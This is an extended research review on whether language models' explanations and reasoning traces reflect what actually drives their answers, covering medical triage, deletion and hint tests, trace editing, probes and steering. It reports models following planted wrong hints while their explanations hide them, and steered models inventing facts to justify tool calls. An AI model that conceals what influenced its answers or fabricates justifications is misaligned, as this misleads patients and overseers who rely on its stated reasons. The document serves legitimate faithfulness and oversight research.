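A model may also encode a danger that its answer does not mention. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and encounter notes, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. Software searched the model's free-text replies for phrases such as "call 911". By this count, the model flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). A probe trained on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. Basu and colleagues call this difference a "knowledge–action gap" of 53 percentage points.

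This figure overstates the gap. The software missed warnings that were worded differently, such as advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the model's detection rate rises to 73% and the gap shrinks to 25 points. Subtracting the detection rate from the AUC is also questionable, because an AUC measures how well a probe ranks cases, not what share of hazards it catches.

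The probe may not have relied on medical knowledge either. Physicians invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.83. The probe also scored 0.96 at the first layer the researchers tested, where a model has done little processing, so vocabulary and style may explain much of its success. The study shows that Qwen's activations contain information that could have improved its answers, but it doesn't show that the model had recognised nearly every hazard.

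Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by changing activations. They used Qwen for three methods. For concept steering, they used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that researchers can turn up or down. The table shows the best result for each method.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
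| Strengthening sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| "Truthfulness" steering | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering did no better than changing concepts at random. The last two methods pushed the activations in the direction that separated correctly flagged hazards from missed ones. At ordinary strength, each lost as many correct warnings as it gained, and even the best result left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Evidently, a direction that a probe can read does not always control the answer.

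This limits what a patient can learn from an explanation. Suppose a model encodes a drug interaction, but the information doesn't affect its recommendation. A faithful explanation would not give the interaction as a reason, even though the patient would want to know about it.

### How benchmarks score triage explanations

Researchers have begun to score explanations as well as recommendations, but they use similar names for different measures. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge 78 of ChatGPT Health's replies from the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The recommendation was acceptable in 84.6% of the replies, but the model rated the explanation as logically supporting the recommendation in only 52.6% and as "faithful" in 30.8%.

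"Faithful" here means that the explanation added no clinical detail to the patient's message. This check can detect invented facts, but it does not show what produced the recommendation. It also penalises correct medical inferences. If a patient lists laboratory results without knowing that they indicate ketoacidosis, an explanation that correctly names the condition has added a diagnosis. Marimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that the check is strict and can flag legitimate inferences. This may be why ChatGPT Health scored 51.3% on cases with only symptoms and 10.3% on those with findings, which give a model more to interpret.

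One of the paper's two examples of fabrication is doubtful. A model suggested postpartum depression in a 29-year-old man caring for a six-week-old baby, which the paper calls biologically impossible. But fathers can have postpartum depression, and Ramaswamy and colleagues list a postpartum mood disorder as the working diagnosis for their scenario about a sleep-deprived new parent. The 52.6% figure for logical support is more relevant here, but it depends on the same small judge, so it is weak evidence that half the explanations failed to match their letters.

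The researchers also tried limiting the reasoning to two or three sentences. Gemma 2 9B then added details much less often, and its "faithfulness" rose from 43.6% to 74.4%, while its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. A shorter explanation contains fewer statements that could be wrong, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that it describes the decision better.

Other benchmarks use narrower checks. *Reason2Decide* (2025) compares a model's triage rationale with a reference rationale and has an AI judge rate how well the model's rationale fits the predicted level. A model could do well on both measures even if it chose the level first and invented a good justification afterwards. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) ties every scoring criterion to a passage in a source text. It also counts safety errors separately, including altering patient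 data, misusing thresholds and treating untested values as known.

The most useful approach to the asthma problem is to score recognition of warning signs separately from the recommended urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* does this for questions about breathing problems. In 50 replies to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs in 44 and recommended an acceptable level of urgency in 42. The corresponding figures for Grok 4.1 were 34 and 31. These totals don't show how often a model recognised every sign but still recommended too low a level of urgency, the error Ramaswamy and colleagues describe. The measures also don't test whether the recognised signs influenced the recommendation.

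### When the explanation must end in one category

After assessing the patient, the model must still choose a fixed category, and its explanation can describe the assessment well without justifying that choice. "This is mild ketoacidosis and it can get worse" is consistent with both C and D. To explain the letter, the model would also have to write something like "I chose C because his potassium is normal and he can drink; if he were vomiting, I would choose D." A doctor could then see that the threshold is unsound, and researchers could test the prediction by adding vomiting to the case.

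An explanation can be faithful even when it seems not to match the chosen category. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues found, by a rough keyword count, that 60% of free-text answers made emergency care conditional on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a question. If the model must then choose a single letter, "see a doctor today, or go to the emergency room if your ketones are high" can become either C or D. The text may accurately describe the model's assessment in both cases, but the letter omits the condition.

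The internal study can't show whether writing an explanation first reduces this problem, because its models chose a letter immediately. In ChatGPT Health's format, the explanation comes first, which could help the medical details influence the recommendation or could lead to a recommendation based on an unsound argument.

One remedy is to allow an answer that means "it depends". Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues added such a category when they rescored the free-text answers. Both AI judges used it for four of Gemma 12B's 60 answers, and a clinician considered three of those four appropriate. The other remedy is to let the conversation continue, so that the patient can check his ketones and report back. *CARE-Bench* (2026) takes a similar approach, testing models on 500 cases in which the patient's information arrives in stages. At each stage, the model must decide whether to ask, reassure,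 refer or send the patient for urgent care. The 11 models tested made persistent errors about when to ask for more information and when to escalate.

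## Does the decision change when the stated reasons are removed?

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test whether ChatGPT Health's advice depended on the reasons it gave, but other researchers have run such tests on medical exam questions.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) print one such question in full. A six-month-old boy with light skin and silver hair keeps getting bacterial infections, and his neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) contain large vacuoles with microbes inside. The answer is Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. A model's trace gave three reasons: the infections suggest an immune deficiency, the skin and hair suggest partial albinism, and the vacuoles point to a defect inside the neutrophils.

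A deletion test removes a fact that the trace cites, such as the silver hair, and checks whether the model still gives the same diagnosis. A hint test adds a suggested answer, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B is a different immune disorder. If the model switches to B and its trace cites the hair and the blood smear but not the hint, the trace omits the reason for the switch. A trace-editing test keeps the case the same and changes the trace. Researchers might cut the trace after its first step, or change "silver hair" to "dark hair", and have the model answer from the edited version.

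*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used an early form of the hint test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One version reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". Biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, and the traces systematically omitted them.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them. The trace changed the model's final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models six kinds of hints. As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced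 its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

### Deleting the facts a trace cites

Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 MedQA questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then redacted one quoted passage at a time from the question and asked it again. The deletions changed GPT-5's answer only 10% of the time, Claude's 12% and Gemini's 11%. The researchers deleted text only from the question, and the model wrote a new trace each time, although the paper describes this as removing reasoning steps.

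The researchers also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and consider this likely evidence of unfaithfulness. For GPT-5, deletions corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. But GPT-5 began with 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, so an average round of deletions corrected about 2.5 answers and spoiled about 4.6. Accuracy fell for all three models (from 92% to 90% for GPT-5, 86% to 78% for Claude and 89% to 84% for Gemini), so on balance the models did need the facts they cited.

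Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions, with three measures. Their explanation stability index is the average similarity between the traces a model writes when it answers the same question ten times. Their perturbation stability score measures how well the answer and explanation survive three rewordings of the question. Their causal faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer:

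CFS = (number of cited concepts *c* for which the answer without *c* differs from the original answer) / (number of cited concepts)

The average score was 0.233, so fewer than one in four cited concepts changed the answer when deleted. Correct answers scored 0.212 and wrong answers 0.398. Bolla and colleagues call this gap the correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts, then justify them with plausible clinical language.

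However, a model may also change its answer when nothing has been deleted. The last column below uses the paper's figures to show the share of the ten repeated runs that differed from the model's usual answer.

| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording | Answer varied on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% | 17% |
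| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% | 27% |

If the deletion test used the same sampling settings as the repeated runs, chance variation could explain nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score. It can't explain MedGemma's score, which is almost six times the rate at which its answers changed across repeated runs. Rewording changed an average of 22.5% of answers across the six models, almost as many as deletion did, though some rewordings may have lost clinical detail.

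Chance variation could also produce part of the correctness paradox. Models tend to be less certain about questions they get wrong, so their answers to those questions will change more often whatever the researchers delete. Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its causal faithfulness score (correlation −0.466). They interpret this as a sign of stable shortcuts, but random changes in the less consistent answers would also produce a negative correlation.

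In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome in a newborn and listed the syndrome itself as one of its five concepts. The printed case doesn't mention the syndrome, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted. They still recorded a changed answer and counted the concept as causal. The model's answer also changed after one of the three rewordings of the case.

### When either of two findings is enough

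An accurate trace can fail a deletion test even without chance variation. Suppose a model diagnoses Chediak–Higashi syndrome whenever it finds silver hair or the unusual vacuoles, and its trace correctly cites each as a sufficient sign.

| Deleted from the case | Diagnosis | Changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chediak–Higashi | |
| Silver hair | Chediak–Higashi | No |
| Vacuoles | Chediak–Higashi | No |
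| Silver hair and vacuoles | Another immune disorder | Yes |

Deleting one finding at a time gives a causal faithfulness score of zero, although both findings contribute to the decision as the trace describes. A model that had memorised the exam question and ignored both findings would also score zero. Only the last row, where both findings are deleted, distinguishes the two models, because the one that had memorised the question might still give the same answer.

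The real question is redundant in two more ways. Afolabi and colleagues redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" but left in the next sentence, where the boy had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". All five answer options are also immune deficiencies, so the infections do little to distinguish between them. A doctor could correctly cite the infections as the first step towards the diagnosis and still choose the same option without them.

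Researchers studying how models use documents have run into the same problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a method that masks each part of a page to find the one an answer depends on, then discards ambiguous cases. The method kept 68% of the questions whose supporting fact appeared once, but only 37% of those whose fact had a copy. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), deleting a passage was a poor way to tell whether a model had taken a claim from that passage or from memory, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models (0.5 is chance).

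Redundancy could also explain the correctness paradox. When several findings in an exam question all point to one disease, the question is easier to answer, and deleting one finding is less likely to change the answer. Correct answers would then have lower causal faithfulness scores even if every trace were accurate. The scores did rise with question difficulty, as this explanation predicts, although Bolla and colleagues had only 23 hard questions. Shortcuts would produce the same pattern, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

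If deleting a fact changes the answer more often than repeating the question does, the fact influenced the answer, and the trace correctly cites it. If the answer stays the same, the fact was not necessary on its own. This refutes a trace that presents the silver hair as decisive, but not one that lists it among several supporting signs. If the answer stays the same after the researchers delete every cited fact together, something outside the trace was enough to produce it. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that single deletions miss interactions between facts and recommend deleting several steps at once. With five cited facts, there are 31 possible combinations to delete, instead of five.

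A trace that lists a father's sweating as a reason for urgent care may be faithful even if the model would have given the same advice based on his chest pain alone.

Two other methods avoid some of these difficulties. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) deletes the facts that the explanation doesn't cite and asks the model again. The new answer can't depend on an uncited fact if the software has removed every trace of it. But the method does nothing about a cited fact that has no effect on the answer.

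The other method is to ask the model for a change that would alter its answer. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried this in a companion study with the same questions and models. They picked another answer option and told the model to make the smallest plausible change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the rewritten case. In one success, MedGemma changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which correctly doubled the dose of heparin, a blood thinner, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini changed the sex of a patient with bowel inflammation from male to female, but its answer stayed the same.

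Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. In 57% of the failures, the change didn't move the answer in the required direction. DeepSeek-R1 answered 82% of the original questions correctly but produced a valid change in only 10% of cases, so a model can do well on an exam without being able to work out what would change its answer. The task may sometimes have been unfair, because the researchers used the first option that differed from the model's answer as the target, and there may be no small change that makes that option correct. Automated judges, mostly GPT-4o-mini, decided whether a change was plausible.

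The companion study also added a description such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to the start of each case, and 20.3% of the answers changed. This result doesn't isolate the influence of race or sex, because some descriptions contradicted the case (one described a 25-year-old woman as a "45-year-old white male") and the models' answers varied from run to run anyway.

### Editing the trace itself

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* deleted sentences from the trace instead of facts from the question. Removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer to a medical question only 1.7% of the time, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". But the model could still find the deleted information in the question, which remained in the prompt. Similarly, if the boy's hair is changed from silver to dark in the trace but not in the question, a model that keeps its diagnosis may have detected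 the error.

The paper also measured how often a single sentence from the trace was enough to recover the answer. For Claude's medical answers, the figure was 89%. The sentiment test's prompt told the model to use only that sentence but also included the original review, and the other tasks used equivalent prompts, so the model may have worked out the answer afresh.

The paper argues that redundancy can't explain why deleting a sentence from GPT-5.4's reasoning changed its verdict on a review only 0.1% of the time. Its argument is that if *k* separate lines of reasoning each lead to the answer, a deletion should change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time, so a rate of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 lines. This reverses the inequality, because if the rate is at most 1/*k*, then *k* is at most 1/0.001, or 1,000. Two lines would be enough to bring the rate down to zero.

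In one of the paper's experiments, removing a sentence from a model's trace changed the answer more often when the evidence was mixed. When a made-up review contained a single clue to its verdict, the removal changed Claude's answer 3% of the time. When the clues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", it changed the answer 35% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 8% to 28%. Results from easy cases therefore don't justify calling a model's reasoning decorative in general.

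A high score can also be misleading. OpenAI's o4-mini is the paper's best example of genuine reasoning, because deleting a sentence changed its verdict on a review 88% of the time. But when given the review and a single sentence, the model reached its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. Guessing "positive" or "negative" at random would have matched about half the time. Blank or unreadable replies may have counted as changed answers, in which case the 88% figure is also unreliable.

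*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines trace editing with the hint test. The experimenters edit the model's thinking text to include a reason for leaving something out of the answer, for instance that it should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. They then check whether the model leaves Einstein out and whether it discloses why. As the title indicates, the inserted reasons affected the output but the models didn't disclose them. Because the inserted reason is the known cause, the experimenters know what a faithful explanation should mention.

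### Planting a hint

Afolabi and colleagues used the same 100 questions for their hint test. Each model had to explain its reasoning in two to four sentences before it answered.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned using the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
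| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude mentioned the hint more often than the other models did, but it followed the hint about as often when it mentioned it (41 of 51 cases) as when it didn't (39 of 49). Following a hint can be reasonable, since a user who supplies the correct answer may know that it's correct. But a patient who reads an argument for the wrong disease needs to know that the argument began with someone else's suggestion.

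A model following a hint that its trace doesn't mention is stronger evidence against the trace than an unchanged answer in a deletion test. An unchanged answer shows only that the test found no effect, which could be due to redundancy, memorisation or an irrelevant fact. In a hint test, the researchers know what caused the change because they added one sentence and the model moved to the option it named. Random variation would not move most of the answers to that option, and redundancy can't explain the change because the model would usually have answered differently without the hint. The trace has therefore omitted something that changed the decision.

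None of the three models acknowledged the hint when it was correct, but this means less because they would have answered about nine in ten of these questions correctly without the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues could have missed subtler acknowledgments because they searched the explanations for phrases such as "the hint suggests". They also saw only the visible explanations. Young studied 12 open-weight models and found, using a keyword count, that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its visible answers.

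Acknowledgment also depends on the kind of hint. Young found that models acknowledged an influential hint 79% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of the time when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 75%, compared with the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Even on the same replies, changing the detection method moved the average across all 12 models from 70% to 83%. A single percentage therefore can't describe how honest a model is about its influences.

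An omitted hint does not make the rest of the trace false. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by taking traces that models had written under the influence of a hint but that never mentioned it. They put each trace after the original question, with the hint removed, and measured how far it raised the probability *p* of the hinted answer:

indirect effect = average of [*p*(original question, hinted trace) − *p*(original question, original trace)]

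When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was clearly above zero in all the small models they tested. The hint shaped the argument, which then helped produce the answer. In the boy's case, the trace might accurately record the reasoning that led to B but leave out why the model began arguing for B.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that sampling more traces often produced one that mentioned the professor. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once for about 90% of questions. This supports their view that many traces that omit a hint are merely incomplete. However, more attempts barely helped with two less conspicuous hints, an answer hidden in metadata and black squares that marked an option. A patient also usually reads only one explanation, and the AI judge that looked for mentions was unreliable, with a precision of 36%.

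A hint test also cannot measure honesty if the hint has no influence. Afolabi and colleagues adapted an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, showing models three worked examples whose correct answer was always B. When the correct answer to the next question was not B, the models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the earlier answers, but it had no influence to report. The researchers suggest that newer models may resist this bias or that MedQA questions may be too straightforward to reveal it.

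### What physicians and patients can judge

Afolabi and colleagues also had the three models answer 30 questions from the medical forum r/AskDocs. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Model | Medical accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Trustworthiness (laypeople) | Ease of understanding (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
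| GPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, while the laypeople trusted all three models about equally. The laypeople noticed that GPT-5 gave more actionable advice, but they found its replies the hardest to understand. Across the 30 questions, the laypeople's trust in Gemini's replies rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings (correlation 0.47). For GPT-5 and Claude, trust and accuracy ratings were almost unrelated (0.03 and 0.12).

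The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, logical consistency and potential harm, although the paper's abstract describes their ratings as assessments of faithfulness. The prompt had asked the model for a concise answer, not an account of how it reached that answer. A physician reading such an account could spot a medical error or a gap in the argument, but could not tell from the text alone whether a hint had changed the model's diagnosis.

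## What do measurements inside the model show about when it decides?

A physician reading a model's diagnosis can't tell whether the model reached it through the written reasoning or chose it first and then wrote reasoning to support it. Hint tests show what changed a decision, but not when the model made it. Researchers therefore look for the decision in the model's activations. If they find it before the model writes any reasoning, the trace may only justify it, but if it appears during the writing, the written steps probably helped to produce it.

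### Reading a decision and pushing it

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many prompts, record its activations at one layer and one token, and label each recording with what the model went on to do. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this for decisions to call a tool, meaning an external program such as a web search. Their probe calculates the probability of a call as

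*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−**w**·**x**))

Here **x** is the list of recorded activations and **w** is a list of weights of the same length. Training adjusts the weights until *p* is high for prompts that led to a call and low for the others. The researchers then test the probe on prompts left out of training.

A steering vector comes from the same kind of recordings. The researchers average the activations that preceded a call, average those that preceded no call, and subtract the second average from the first:

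**v** = **μ**(call) − **μ**(no call)

While the model runs, Esakkiraja and colleagues replace its activations **h** with **h** + α**v**. α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from a call. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) before calls and (1, 2) otherwise. Then **v** would be (2, −1), and a strength of 1 would turn the average "no call" state into the average "call" state. They used strengths from 4 to 30, so they changed the activations by much more than the average difference between the two decisions.

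### Tool calls that a probe can predict

One study tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Each item pairs a user's request with a list of tools, which may or may not include a suitable one. Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes predicted whether they would call a tool with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning trace, then recovered to almost perfect accuracy by its end. The early and late predictions agreed in more than 80% of cases, compared with about half for two unrelated predictions. Most decisions therefore seem to have stayed the same, but some apparently changed during the reasoning.

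The researchers then steered each model on 100 new requests where it had not called a tool and 100 where it had. The table shows how often the decision flipped at the highest steering strength.

| Model | Benchmark | Pushed towards a call: flipped | Pushed away from a call: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 21% | 11% |
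| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 79% | 58% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. A vector built from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the effect.

In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that the tool can't play music and told the user so. With a steering strength of 12, the model began its trace in much the same way, noting that the request was about playing music and not about volume. But it then reasoned that the user wanted the song and the available function was the volume control, concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and made the call. The user had not mentioned volume or given a number. Someone reading this trace would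 think the model had misunderstood the tool, when the steering vector caused the call.

Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered replies with the originals. They agreed on how to classify 161 replies in which steering had produced a new call. In 108 of these, the trace relied on invented facts, values or intentions, and in another 48 it mentioned an obstacle but gave a weak reason for dismissing it. When steering had prevented a call, only 4 of the 88 traces they agreed on contained invented support. Most of the others showed hesitation, a change of direction or a smooth argument for the new decision. For example, a model looking for a unisex salon in Pleasanton started to treat the missing state name as a problem and never ran the search. The task itself may explain much of this difference, because there is usually some reason for caution but no honest argument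 for using a volume control to play a song.

These flips don't prove that the models had decided before they reasoned. The researchers calculated the vector from activations recorded before the trace, but they added it while the model read the prompt and again at every token it wrote, so it could have changed the decision by changing the reasoning. Two results suggest that it partly did. Qwen's decisions flipped more often with reasoning than without it (62% against 29% when steered towards a call on When2Call), although a longer reply also gives the vector more tokens to act on. And in every comparison, the unsteered model had reasoned for longer, on average, about the decisions that flipped than about those that didn't. For Qwen on When2Call, the unsteered traces averaged 537 tokens for calls that steering prevented and 208 for calls that it didn't, so steering may mostly have overturned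 decisions that were not yet settled.

Steering one token at a time gives better evidence of timing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers suppressed these features and strengthened one for "green", which changed the last word when done at the line break but had no effect at later tokens. The model had therefore planned its ending by the line break and written the second line to fit, though the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

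### Easy questions and hard ones

How much a probe can read before the trace depends on whether the model needs the trace. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models yes-or-no questions. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a social interaction was acceptable, whether a statement about sport was plausible and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning and trained probes to predict the final answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model:

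| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC of the probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted the answer better on tasks where reasoning helped less. Its AUC was lowest for logical deduction, ranging from 0.69 to 0.88 across all five models.

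The anachronism result is particularly strong. The model's answers were right about 88% of the time, so a probe that detected only whether a sentence contained an anachronism would predict them with an AUC of about 0.88. The actual AUC was 0.999, which means the probe also predicted the model's mistakes and had evidently picked up the model's own leaning.

But a predictable answer can still depend on the written reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. One exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52% changed, although the probe had predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.956. When they supplied a misleading argument instead, more than half of each model's answers on the anachronism task changed. An answer that a probe predicts almost perfectly may therefore be the one the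 model will give if nothing in its reasoning contradicts it.

Steering these models towards the wrong answer produced two kinds of bad trace. In some, the model stated a false premise. For example, when judging a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, it wrote that he was a basketball player and answered accordingly. In others, it stated only true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues take the second kind as a sign that the answer can be produced without relying on the written argument. But they also added the steering vector at the tokens where the model wrote its answer, and they acknowledge that this may just have made the word "yes" or "no" more likely. Vectors of the same size in random directions also flipped some answers, though always fewer. In the one reasoning model they tried, probes predicted the answer with some success, but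 steering rarely changed it.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for early signs of what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model switches to a hinted answer and argues for it without mentioning the hint. They gave three open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and kept only the traces that never mentioned it. Before the models had written anything, probes predicted which answers would switch to the hinted option with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82.

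A narrower task was to separate answers that had switched because of the hint from answers that would have matched it anyway. The early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the finished trace, and probes on the activations at the end of the trace did better. A reader who has only the text is therefore missing information that the activations contain.

These results could occur even if the model had not chosen the hinted answer in advance. On the narrower task, a probe could succeed by detecting how attractive the hinted option would have been without the hint. A model that already favors option B will choose it with or without the hint, but a model that would otherwise reject B will choose it only if the hint changes its answer. The probe could detect this preference before the model had decided whether to follow the hint.

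### Why a readable answer may not be a decision

Suppose a model compares four cereals and eventually chooses the oat flakes. Just before it writes "the corn flakes are cheaper", its activations must contain the information it needs to write "corn flakes". A probe could detect "corn flakes" at that point, and a researcher might conclude that the model had chosen them.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by training two probes on the same activations. One predicted the candidate the model was about to name, and the other predicted its final answer. They used synthetic puzzles with several candidates and examined the token before the model first named a wrong one. They included only traces in which the model had not yet named the right answer at that point but ended with it.

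| Model | Next candidate named: probe accuracy (chance) | Final answer: probe accuracy (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probes almost always predicted which candidate came next but did little better than chance on the final answer. Qwen's final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the answer, the probe's accuracy was 18%, which is chance. It rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. Testing only the last token before the answer would have shown a strong signal, which a researcher might have mistaken for evidence of an earlier decision.

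Han and colleagues also replaced the full activations from just before the model named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. They treat this experiment as exploratory, but it suggests that the candidate the model names next can be largely separate from its final answer, at least on these puzzles.

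The pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. At the layer where both signals were strongest, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by 23. The first probe could predict the final answer even before the trace had mentioned any option. When the model later answered wrongly, this probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12% of the time, so it was not just detecting the correct answer.

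The two experiments used different models, tasks, probes and positions in the text, so Han and colleagues can't tell which difference reversed the result. The tasks are a plausible reason. Llama answered the puzzles no better than chance without reasoning and got 51% right with reasoning, so it can't have had most of the answers in advance. MMLU questions often test facts that a model can recall at once.

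Besides the imminent word, a probe may pick up features of the prompt instead of a decision. BFCL's tool-call test combines requests that fit the available tools with requests that don't, and some When2Call items offer no tools. A program that only counted words might predict many of the models' decisions from such differences. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't compare their probes with such a program, so it is unclear how much of the probes' AUC reflects a decision rather than an easily recognised type of request.

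A model may still be deciding even when a probe can read its own leaning. Suppose a model leans one way after reading each prompt, and its reasoning then reverses that leaning in one case out of ten. A probe that read the initial leaning perfectly would still predict the final decisions with an AUC of about 0.9, and its errors would be exactly the cases in which the reasoning determined the outcome.

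A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model may store the information in a form that the probe can't detect. For example, Qwen3-8B usually chose an acceptable triage letter, although a probe found almost no sign of emergencies in its activations just before the letter. Han and colleagues tested their puzzle probe by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe detected the signal even at a tenth of full strength, but it could still have missed an answer stored in a different form.

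### A decision that forms late

In one model, the decision whether to interrupt a conversation became readable only near the end of the trace, even though it seems as simple as deciding whether to call a tool. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at given moments whether to speak or stay silent. It might speak up, for example, because the group had agreed on the wrong deadline. Writing out its reasoning made the model interrupt less often when it should have stayed silent (23.2% of those moments, down from 98.9%), but it also made the model stay silent more often when it should have spoken (57.9%, up from 2.6%).

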